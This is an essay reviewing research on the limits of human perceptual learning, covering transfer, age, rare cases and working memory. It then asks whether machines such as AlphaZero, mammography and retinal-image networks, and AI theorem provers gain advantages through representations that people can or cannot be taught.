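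The method can also carry learning from one sense to another. In *A supramodal and conceptual representation of subsecond time revealed with perceptual learning*, people who practised judging very short intervals between sounds also got better at judging intervals between flashes, but only about 60% as much as people who had practised with flashes. Eight others practised with sounds and also did an unrelated visual task, judging contrast. They improved at timing flashes as much as the people who had practised with flashes.

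Cochrane, Sekuler and Bennett (2026), in *The Effect of Double Training on Position Transfer of Learning*, tested double training with more complex images. People learned to identify five textures or faces that always appeared above the point they were looking at, and another five that always appeared below it. When the two sets swapped places, people identified the textures as well as before. With faces, learning transferred fully only for those first shown above the point, possibly because the eyes, the most useful part for telling faces apart, are closer to the centre of gaze when a face moves below it. When people trained on faces and textures together, the learning transferred only partly.

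It is still hard to predict when learning will transfer. Le Dantec and Seitz (2012), in *High Resolution, High Capacity, Spatial Specificity in Perceptual Learning*, trained people to find a target at 24 locations, and they remained clearly better there than at 12 untrained ones. But when people in *The N2pc* study practised a search task on one side of their visual field, 83% of the improvement transferred to the other side without double training. According to *Bottom-up and top-down influences at untrained conditions determine perceptual learning specificity*, simply flashing a pattern at the new location while people practise elsewhere does not help learning transfer, perhaps because they suppress whatever lies outside where they are attending.

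More practice can make learning less likely to transfer. *Within-quadrant position and orientation specificity after extensive orientation discrimination learning* notes that many studies find learning becomes tied to one position and feature after long training at the limit of a person's ability. *Asymmetric transfer* compares this to overfitting, in which a learner fits particular examples so closely that the learning does not extend to others.

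Experts are partly protected from this because their work is varied. A radiologist sees a new patient every time, with the abnormality in a different place. But experts' skills can still be narrow. Chess players, for example, lose much of their quick recognition when letters replace the usual symbols. Most of the evidence that more varied training helps comes from simple laboratory tasks, and it is not known whether such training would broaden a chess master's perception.

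Brain stimulation might eventually help too. In an experiment described by He and colleagues, people practised detecting contours while receiving a weak electric current. Stimulating the back of the brain increased how much they learned, while stimulating the parietal area, further forward, helped the learning transfer to contours with a different curvature. But He and colleagues warn that results of such studies vary a great deal between laboratories.

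### Starting too late

Harvard neuroscientists tested the effect of age directly by giving young and adult macaques the same training (Srihasam, Mandeville and colleagues, 2012, *Behavioral and anatomical consequences of early versus late symbol training in macaques*). They taught the monkeys 26 symbols, each worth a different amount of juice. The digit 3 earned three drops, for example, and the highest-valued letter earned 25. The monkeys chose between two symbols at a time.

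According to a summary on the blog Paper a Day Challenge (2012), the monkeys trained every day for two years. The young monkeys became much better with the symbols than the adults, but the two groups did equally well when dots showed the amount of juice, so the adults' trouble was not with the task in general. Brain scans of three young monkeys each showed a region that responded more to the learned symbols than to unfamiliar shapes. Scans of two trained adults showed no such region.

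*Novel domain formation reveals proto-architecture in inferotemporal cortex* (Srihasam, Vincent and Livingstone, 2014) reports that seven young monkeys learned three sets of symbols and developed a separate region for each set. Few animals were tested, and it is unclear how much the regions matter, because the monkeys that knew the symbols best did not have larger or more strongly responding ones. The adults' lower fluency is better evidence for an effect of age than the regions are.

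Human adults seem more adaptable than this, since people who learn to read as adults develop a brain region that responds to text. The Seattle Star's *How the brain learns to read* (2018) reports that this region grew slowly over several months in one adult, and that its activity is less closely related to reading speed in adults than in children.

A recent result may also complicate the comparison between monkeys. Yang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid formation of a word-selective area in macaque IT through visual experience*, recorded a word-selective region forming in two macaques after only about 20 sessions of looking at Chinese words. The region also responded more strongly to words the monkeys had not trained on. This would count against a strict age limit if the monkeys were adults, but the conference abstract does not give their ages.

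#### Foreign speech sounds

Japanese has no separate "r" and "l", and adults who grew up speaking only Japanese find the English sounds hard to tell apart. Logan, Lively and Pisoni's six Japanese speakers became more reliable at this with training, so *The criticome as the window of becoming* overstates the case when it describes the ability as lost if children do not use it early. But a native representation would require hearing the difference effortlessly in fast conversation, which is a higher standard than becoming more reliable.

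Part of the difficulty may be that adults hear foreign sounds as versions of native ones. *Neural correlates of foreign speech imitation* compared brain activity while people listened to and imitated foreign speech. The patterns for foreign and native speech were more alike in adults than in children. Adults trained as singers imitated some of the foreign sounds better than other adults. Relevant practice may therefore help, though people with a good ear may also be more likely to take up singing.

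#### Absolute pitch

Absolute pitch is the ability to name a musical note without hearing another note for comparison. Perhaps one person in 10,000 has it. Researchers have long believed that it requires musical training in early childhood, and *Cognitive control in music*, a paper from January 2026, still describes a critical period that ends around age seven or eight.

Wong, Cheung and colleagues (2025) challenged this in *Learning fast and accurate absolute pitch judgment in adulthood*, a study of an eight-week online course for adult musicians. People started with a single note and added others as they improved. To pass the last level for each new note, they had to name the notes learned so far with 90% accuracy in about one to two seconds. Forty-eight people began the course. Most dropped out or fell behind, and one listened to reference notes during the final test, which was against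 the rules. That left 12 for the analysis.

These 12 people practised for about 21 hours on average and learned to name about seven of the 12 notes at the required level. They improved much less on a stricter test, which used a different digital piano and gave no feedback. Consecutive notes in this test were always more than an octave apart, which makes it hard to work out one note from the last. Average accuracy rose from 14% to 32%, where guessing would give about 8%. Someone who could name seven notes with 90% accuracy should score above 50%, so much of what they had learned did not carry over to the new conditions. With guitar notes, accuracy did not reliably improve.

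Two people did far better than the rest, with 89% and 78% correct and an average response time of about 1.5 seconds. One of them began musical training only at 24. Both had already scored 36% before the course, which is well above guessing but less than half of what people with absolute pitch usually score. Without these two, the average rose from about 9% to 21%. A third person passed every level of the course but did badly on the test, and admitted working out the notes during the course by comparing them with samples.

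Two earlier studies also had some success. In *Is it impossible to acquire absolute pitch in adulthood?* (Wong, Lui and colleagues, 2019), adults trained for 12 to 40 hours, and some learned all 12 notes. In *Absolute pitch can be learned by some adults* (Van Hedger, Heald and Nusbaum, 2019), the best learner passed every test and still had the skill four months later, but the two best learners had scored 60–70% on a test before they started.

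In their 2025 paper, Wong and colleagues estimate that about one adult in seven across their studies learned all 12 notes. Only two of the 48 people who began the latest course learned all 12 and then demonstrated it on the test, though many of the others left for reasons unrelated to ability. The results show that some adults can acquire absolute pitch, but not that most can.

Longer training might help more adults. Children take between a year and a half and three years to learn all 12 notes, and no adult in these studies practised for nearly that long. Age may therefore slow learning rather than prevent it. To find out, researchers would have to give children and adults the same training for the same length of time.

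### Too few examples

A common estimate is that becoming a chess master takes 10,000 hours of practice. Someone who studied one case every ten seconds for that long would see 3.6 million cases. Few professionals work that fast, and the cases that matter most are often rare.

The table shows how many examples of a rare condition a person could expect to see. The second column is for a specialist who reads 7,000 mammograms a year for 30 years, which is 210,000 in total. The third is for Heimer Carlson's 55 million chicks.

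| How often it occurs | 3.6 million cases | 210,000 mammograms | 55 million chicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,600 | 210 | 55,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 36 | 2 | 550 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 or 4 | 0.2 | 55 |

These are averages, and some people will see fewer examples of a condition. If a person sees n cases and a condition occurs with probability p, the chance of never seeing it is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. The mammogram specialist has about a 12% chance of never seeing a condition that occurs once in 100,000 cases, and about an 81% chance of never seeing one that occurs once in a million.

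Combinations become rare even faster. Suppose three signs each appear in one case in 100, independently of each other. A given pair will appear once in 10,000 cases, and all three together once in a million. The specialist would see each pair about 21 times in a career, but would probably never see all three together. This is a serious obstacle to learning the higher-order relations that distinguish experts from novices.

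Chick sexing shows how rare cases prolong training. The professionals in Biederman and Shiffrar's study said they reached 95% accuracy after an average of 2.4 months, and their best accuracy usually came within a year. But they needed an average of 3.3 years to reach full skill, largely because they had to learn so many rare types. At about a million birds a year, that is 3.3 million chicks, almost as many cases as in the 10,000-hour calculation, but they worked so quickly that it would have taken them only about 3,400 hours.

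The sexers had good reason to learn the rare types. In the 1960s, one hatchery paid one cent for each bird sexed correctly and charged 35 cents for each mistake. At those rates, a sexer needed slightly more than 97% accuracy to break even.

Whether a person has enough examples to learn something also depends on how many it takes, and some things take far fewer than others. Kahneman and Klein point out that a child does not need thousands of animals to tell dogs from cats. The novices in the chick experiment needed only a few sketches and a short explanation. A shortage of examples matters most when nobody can say what to look for and the learner has to pick up a faint pattern from experience alone.

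Experts can also sometimes recognise that a case is unusual without having seen anything like it. Kahneman and Klein count this as a sign of real expertise, since it prompts a doctor to stop relying on first impressions and start investigating. But recognising that a case is unusual is not enough to identify it.

More time raises this limit very slowly, because doubling the length of a career only doubles the number of examples. Teaching can raise it much more. Biederman and Shiffrar suggest an album of rare chicks, which would let learners compare similar types side by side without waiting years to see them. If a condition occurs once in 100,000 cases, a trainee would have to read about 10 million cases to see as many examples as an album of 100 contains. That would take the mammogram specialist more than 1,400 years. Somebody must first collect the examples, though, and for the rarest combinations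 there may not be 100 in the world.

### Too much to hold in mind

Practice helps chess players remember more of a board mainly by making their chunks larger. It does not seem to give them more slots in working memory, each of which holds one chunk. Even the masters in Gobet and Clarkson's experiment usually recalled no more than three chunks. If masters had extra slots, they should also have a much bigger advantage on random boards than they do. Templates can explain how masters recall several boards without extra slots.

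The number of memory slots hardly matters to a chess master remembering a single position. Three of the largest chunks, at 15 pieces each, would cover 45 pieces, more than the maximum of 32 on a chessboard. Learners can therefore make up for having few slots if they have already built large enough chunks.

New representations may be harder to build when their parts have no meaning by themselves. When CHREST builds up a castled king piece by piece, each stage is a useful pattern. Some categories have no such stages. Biederman and Shiffrar give the example of identifying a tank by the rule "six wheels on the ground and a curved hatch cover", where neither feature is enough alone, and they describe such rules as extraordinarily difficult to learn. A rule that combined five or six independent features might require a learner to compare all of them at once across many examples, which would probably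 exceed working memory.

The limit also affects what people can do with the units they have. A chess player calculating ahead has to track moves that have not yet happened, and most people lose their place trying to multiply 17 by 24 in their heads. Larger units help here too, but people still have to hold several intermediate results in mind.

Some researchers have tried to increase the capacity itself. *Up, down, and all around?* distinguishes training people to hold more items from training them to hold each item more precisely. It cites earlier evidence that gains in the number of items can carry over from one kind of judgement to another, such as from colour to orientation. If that holds up, capacity may not be completely fixed. But people may instead be holding more items because they have learned to group them or spread their attention better, without gaining any slots.

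No known method reliably adds slots, so in practice people work around the limit. More practice gives them larger units. Teachers can introduce a complex pattern in smaller parts, if those parts make sense separately. People can also write things down, as they do when they multiply large numbers on paper. This lets them solve problems too large to hold in their heads, but they still have to work through the steps instead of seeing the answer at a glance.

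## Whether the human ceiling is the gap a machine could exploit

Human perceptual learning has a limit, whether because examples run out, working memory fills up or nobody can say what to look for. A machine might not have the same limit. If it could learn to recognize at a glance structure that people have to work out or miss altogether, it would have a different kind of advantage from faster calculation.

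The philosopher Nick Bostrom described such an advantage in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Besides machines that think faster than people or work together in large numbers, he considers a "quality superintelligence". According to *Superintelligence 5*, an online reading group's summary of the chapter, such a system could do intellectual work that people in practice cannot do at all, without necessarily being better or faster at what they can do. Bostrom compares people to animals, which do not acquire most human abilities even with intensive training. By the same reasoning, there may be possible talents that no human has. For example, a machine might have dedicated processes as powerful as human vision for subjects in which people must rely on slow general reasoning.

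Those processes would amount to native representations that people lack. In an essay on Edge, Bostrom suggests that such qualitative advantages are harder to predict than extra processing power and memory, but may matter more.

In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016), Kaj Sotala tries to assess whether machines could surpass human experts, using research on those experts. Sotala divides expertise into mental representations and the ability to use them in mental simulations. Gary Klein had found that people's simulations tend to involve only about three causes and six steps, and Sotala expects machines to manage far more. Sotala also expects machines to find patterns that human experts never would. A later version of the paper adds that the size of the birth canal and the energy a brain consumes help to limit human intelligence. These constraints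 are unrelated to how useful further learning would be, so it would be a strange coincidence if the benefits ended at the human limit.

This makes a gap plausible in general but does not show that one exists in any particular field. Sotala also gives a reason to expect any gap to be small. Experts learn to act on the fewest cues that are enough for the task, so their representations may already be close to the best available, and a machine that learned the same task might end up with similar ones.

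The claim that the human ceiling gives machines an opening has four premises:

1. There is a bound on the representations that people can acquire.
2. Machines can acquire useful representations beyond that bound.
3. These representations, rather than speed, search, memory or consistency, produce the machine's advantage.
4. People cannot catch up by being taught what the machine has learned.

All four conditions have to hold. If a machine won by searching more, the human ceiling would have little to do with its win. And if people could learn what the machine had learned, teaching them would close the gap.

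### Limits that machines do not share

The first premise holds in the sense that nobody can learn everything in one career, but not every human limit is a gap a machine could exploit.

If a field contains no regularities, a machine has nothing to learn either. Small errors in a weather forecast grow with time, and looking further ahead can require exponentially more measurements, for people and machines alike. Even in fields that are hard to predict, people may be further from the limit than they appear. Sotala describes a forecasting tournament in which the best participants predicted events 300 days away more accurately than the others predicted events 100 days away. Weather forecasting itself was mostly guesswork until meteorologists had a theory, so a field can look unpredictable just because nobody has the right tools yet.

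If people only need to be told what to look for, as the novice chick sexers did, they could catch up with a machine within minutes. A gap caused by seeing too few examples lasts longer. The largest network in the study of retinal photographs described below was trained on 1,779,020 images, and a specialist who read 7,000 a year would need about 254 years to see as many.

Working memory could also leave a lasting gap. Sotala thinks a machine with more of it could master much more complicated wholes at once. Such a machine would need a suitable design as well as more hardware. Adding memory chips to a computer that simulated a brain would not give the simulated brain more working memory, because the limit may come from how the brain is organised.

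### Chess without search

*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) dates superhuman computer chess to the 1990s matches between IBM's Deep Blue and the world champion Garry Kasparov. Kellman and Massey's 2013 statement that a chess grandmaster could beat the best program was therefore already out of date. Those early programs used human knowledge of chess and won by calculating far more variations than a person could, so their success is evidence for the power of search rather than for better representations.

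AlphaZero, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned chess by playing against itself. It combines a search with a neural network that takes in a position, suggests moves and estimates who will win. In *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested how well such a network could play alone. They trained one on 10 million games whose moves had been scored by Stockfish, a conventional program that searches. The network rates each legal move once and picks the best, without looking further ahead. In blitz games against people on Lichess, it reached a rating of 2895. Ratings there run higher than official ones, but this is still grandmaster level.

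CHREST, a program that also chose moves by recognising patterns, played weakly. The network's strength shows that CHREST was limited by its own patterns, not by recognition in general. The network probably recognised patterns better than its human opponents did, since they could also calculate a little. This is good evidence for the second premise.

It is weaker evidence for the third. Blitz gives people little time to calculate, so the results do not show that the network could beat the same opponents in slow games. Search also still adds a great deal. In the same study, AlphaZero with a short search was rated more than 600 points above its own network playing alone. The standard rating formula predicts that a player rated 600 points below an opponent will score only about 3%.

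Even a network with no search program attached may look ahead. Jenner and colleagues studied a network from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024). They found that its choice of move depended on internal information about moves later in the same line. So the distinction between seeing a good move and calculating it, which works fairly well for people, may not apply neatly to networks.

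A strong network may detect different features of a position than a grandmaster does, or the same features more accurately. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could read many human chess concepts from the network's internal activity, although it was trained without human games. This fits Sotala's expectation that people and machines will arrive at similar representations.

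Schut and colleagues looked for what AlphaZero and grandmasters do not share. In separate runs, they fed AlphaZero's network 17,184 positions from its own games or from grandmasters' games, and counted how many independent dimensions its responses filled. In one late layer, the count was 8,269 for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for the human ones, a difference of about 5%. They take this as a sign that AlphaZero has concepts that people lack. But the method only measures how AlphaZero's network encodes human games, so it could miss an idea that a grandmaster understands but rarely has a reason to play.

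### Mammograms read with a machine

A comparison from medicine has more practical importance. In a Swedish randomised trial of about 106,000 women, radiologists with AI support detected 80.5% of breast cancers at screening, while pairs of radiologists without it detected 73.8%. Gommers and colleagues reported these results in *The Lancet* in January 2026 and found no increase in false alarms.

The program clearly helped, but the trial does not reveal how. It scored each examination for risk, which determined whether one or two radiologists would read it, and it marked suspicious areas. Any of several things could have raised detection:

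- The program may respond to signs of cancer that radiologists cannot see.
- It may draw attention to signs that they can see but would have overlooked.
- It does not get tired, and it gives the same image the same score every time.
- Radiologists may look harder when they know that an examination is high-risk.

Only the first of these is a better representation. Combining two readers who make different mistakes could also help. If each finds 60% of cancers, together they will find 60% if they always miss the same ones, but 84% if their misses are independent. A radiologist and a program might miss fewer of the same cancers than two radiologists do, even if neither is better than the other.

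The size of the gain is also uncertain. Cancers that surfaced between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, a difference that could be due to chance. If those are the cancers that screening missed, the detection rates imply that radiologists with AI found about 29% more cancers than those without. That increase is much larger than the 12% fall, which suggests that some of the extra cancers were growing slowly and would not have surfaced before the next screening.

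Researchers could test the first explanation by showing radiologists the locations of tumours that the program detected and radiologists missed. If the radiologists saw the tumours at once, the program had mainly shown them where to look. If they still saw nothing unusual, the program was probably using information that they had not learned to extract.

### Telling sex from a photograph of the retina

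Identifying a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina separates representation from the alternatives more clearly. Eye doctors can examine thousands of these photographs without learning to do it, and they have no reason to learn because the patient's records give the answer. Neural networks can do it, and in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method* (2023), Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues tried to find out how and then teach people to do the same.

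The researchers trained a network on 3,306 retinal photographs and then made pictures showing what influenced its answers. Some highlighted the parts of a retina that mattered most, while others altered a photograph until the network classed it as more male or more female. Blood vessels and the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye, seemed important. The researchers turned these impressions into 14 hypotheses that they could test by measurement.

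Nine of the hypotheses held up in 100 new photographs, and five of those held up again in another 400. On average, men's retinas had longer blood vessels with more branches and branching points. The vessels also covered more of the upper outer part of the retina, and the area around the optic disc was darker.

Twenty-six ophthalmologists and 31 people with no experience of retinal images then took an untimed test. In each of 100 trials, they saw one man's retina and one woman's and chose which was the man's. They spent about 15 minutes on a lesson and 50 practice pairs with feedback, then took the test again. The ophthalmologists improved from 51.6% to 65.9% correct, and the others from 52.0% to 66.2%. Years of looking at retinas gave the ophthalmologists no advantage. Delavari and colleagues compare this result to the way novices learned to sex chicks from a sheet of instructions.

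#### Comparing people with networks

Researchers usually report a network's performance as an AUC, which can be compared directly with the human score here. As with the mammograms, an AUC measures how often the right member of a pair gets the higher score. A person who picks out the man's retina when shown one from a man and one from a woman is doing the same ranking, so 65.9% correct is equivalent to an AUC of about 0.66. The comparison would not work if people had judged one photograph at a time, because their score would also depend on how readily they said "male".

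The table combines the results with those of three other networks that Delavari and colleagues list.

| Learner | Photographs used in training | AUC or equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| People, after 15 minutes | 50 pairs | 0.66 |
| Network | 1,746 | 0.72 |
| Delavari and colleagues' network | 3,306 | 0.66 and 0.73 on two sets of photographs |
| Network | 173,819 | 0.93 |
| Network | 1,779,020 | 0.97 |

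Delavari and colleagues conclude that people matched their small network and absorbed all the knowledge extracted from it. This is roughly right for that network, but not for the largest one. If the evidence follows normal curves with equal spread, an AUC of 0.66 corresponds to a d′ of about 0.6, and an AUC of 0.97 to about 2.7, where d′ is the measure used for radiologists' first impressions.

The best figures may overstate the networks' accuracy. The network that Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021) described in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* had an AUC of 0.93. *Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology* reports that it classified 86.5% of photographs correctly on its original data but 78.6% on data from elsewhere. In *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild on fundus photography*, Munk, Kurmann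 and colleagues (2021) worked with 135,667 photographs from an ordinary mix of hospital patients and reached an AUC of 0.80. That is a d′ of about 1.2, still twice what people achieved.

Neither speed nor search can explain the difference, because people had as long as they liked and the task has no moves to search. Inconsistency might explain some of it. People may judge the same pair differently on different days, and researchers could measure the effect by showing each pair several times and combining the answers. But people would have to be very inconsistent to account for the whole gap. The gap is the clearest sign in these studies that a machine can gain an advantage through representation alone.

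#### Why people stopped at 66%

It would be a mistake to treat 66% as a human ceiling. The lesson could teach only the features that the researchers had found, and those features are weak. In the 400 photographs, the average difference between men and women on the five measures was between 0.19 and 0.30 standard deviations. If the five were independent, a perfect observer could combine them as follows:

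√(0.30² + 0.27² + 0.24² + 0.21² + 0.19²) ≈ 0.55

This is a d′ of 0.55, which means choosing correctly in about 65% of pairs. The true figure would be lower, because three of the five describe the length and branching of the same vessels. So people may already have been getting almost all they could from what they had been taught. The estimate is rough, because the differences were much larger in the first 100 photographs and people may have picked up other clues while practising.

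People also did better during practice than afterwards. While practicing, they were told after each pair whether they had been right, and the ophthalmologists scored 74% and the others 80%. The practice pairs might have been easier, or some of the learning might have faded quickly.

Nobody in the study trained for more than about 15 minutes. Raat and colleagues' novices had nine sessions to learn the gist of mammograms, and a similar course with several thousand retinal photographs would test the fourth premise much better. If people levelled off near 70% while a network reached 95% on the same photographs, that would be strong evidence of a ceiling. If they kept improving, the original gap would have been due only to lack of practice.

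### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Chess allows a test with learners who already have decades of practice. Schut and colleagues looked in AlphaZero for chess concepts that human players might not have, and tried to teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

They began with positions where two versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. For each one, they compared the continuation AlphaZero preferred with weaker ones it had considered. At every step, the network's activity is a long list of numbers, z. The researchers looked for a list of weights, v, that gave the preferred line at least as high a score as the weaker line throughout:

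v · z(preferred) ≥ v · z(weaker)

Among the lists that satisfied this condition, they chose the one whose weights had the smallest total size, which makes most of the weights zero. They treated this list, v, as a concept. For concepts about avoiding something, they reversed the inequality.

Most of the concepts were of little use. Schut and colleagues kept only those they could teach to an earlier version of AlphaZero, which removed 97.6% of them. They then removed 27.1% of the remainder because those did not seem specific to AlphaZero's games, leaving fewer than two in every hundred. They compare finding meaningful new knowledge in a network to finding a needle in a haystack.

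Each grandmaster solved four puzzles on each of three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |

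(The 2023 preprint gives the last score as 44%, which would be 7 out of 16.) Altogether, the grandmasters solved 25% of the puzzles before and 47% after. They did better on eight of the 13 concepts, the same on three and worse on two.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop two squares further to provoke the opponent into pushing a pawn, then brought it back to the grandmaster's square. The pawn move weakened the opponent's king, which in one line of play later allowed a queen sacrifice for two less valuable pieces. Without that weakness, the sacrifice would have lost. The grandmaster called the idea "clever", and his or her score on this concept rose from zero to two out of four.

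The results suggest that people can learn at least some of what AlphaZero knows, but the experiment was too small to show how much. No comparison group tried the second set of puzzles without studying AlphaZero's solutions. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the grandmasters might simply have learned to expect strange, complicated answers. They think this is less likely for players who look for unusual ideas all the time, but a control group would have settled the question.

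The experiment tested only concepts that an earlier network could learn from a few examples. This excluded 97.6% of the concepts. Many of those are probably meaningless, but any that are useful and hard to teach are the ones that would support the fourth premise, and the experiment could not have found them.

It is also unclear whether the grandmasters acquired a new representation. The puzzles were hard enough to need long analysis, and nobody tested whether the new ideas came to mind at a glance. In the preprint, Schut and colleagues note that players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in the second set of puzzles but decided against it. They did not trust the idea even when they saw it, perhaps because old habits were stronger. A player with a native representation of the concept would have had less trouble trusting it.

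AlphaZero's ideas may not be entirely new, since many combine familiar themes in unfamiliar ways. Schut and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero puts less emphasis on keeping valuable pieces than human players do and switches more readily from one side of the board to the other. If that is the main difference, people already have most of the necessary units and would need to learn when to use them. That could make AlphaZero's knowledge easier to teach than a mammogram texture that nobody has named.

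### What people can learn from AI proofs

Mathematics in 2026 provides some encouraging evidence about how much people can absorb. In October, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing assumption about how hard certain logic problems are for a computer, on which many other results depended. A computer had checked the proof line by line. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) that researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

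In November, an AI system at the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which concerns how much faster quantum computers can be than ordinary ones. Scott Aaronson wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (November 2026) that human experts had gone through and understood the proof.

In both cases, people had failed for years to find an argument and then understood one soon after a machine produced it. In the first case, they even improved on it. This counts against the strongest version of the fourth premise, that what machines discover will be beyond human understanding.

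People can understand a proof without being able to see what led to it. Readers can check its steps one at a time, using pencil and paper to make up for limited working memory, so a proof is an unusually good way to pass on a discovery to people. But it need not contain whatever made the system try one approach rather than another, just as a list of AlphaZero's moves does not contain the network that chose them. A better test would be whether mathematicians who have studied several AI proofs become quicker at finding the next one themselves.

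The proofs also give little evidence about whether representation was responsible. The system that proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture found the proof on the third day of a run, so it had plenty of time to try ideas that fail. It might have recognised a promising approach that mathematicians had overlooked, or it might have tried far more approaches than they had time for.

If the important knowledge stays inside the network, people need a way to extract it. In December 2026, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that a complete account of how a model worked had proved difficult to obtain. The team is making better progress with tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, but does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a main safeguard. Extraction was also difficult in the two teaching experiments. The retinal researchers recovered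 five weak features from a network, and the chess researchers discarded almost every concept they extracted. The people taught in both studies still learned something from these few features and concepts.

The main obstacle to catching up may therefore be extracting and explaining what machines have learned, rather than people's ability to learn it. Better tools could help with this, but teaching would still be slow. As Bostrom points out in his essay on Edge, each new copy of a machine can start with everything its predecessors knew, while each new radiologist or chess player has to learn from the beginning. People might be able to learn any one of a machine's representations and still fall behind, because machines acquire new ones faster than people can be trained to use them.
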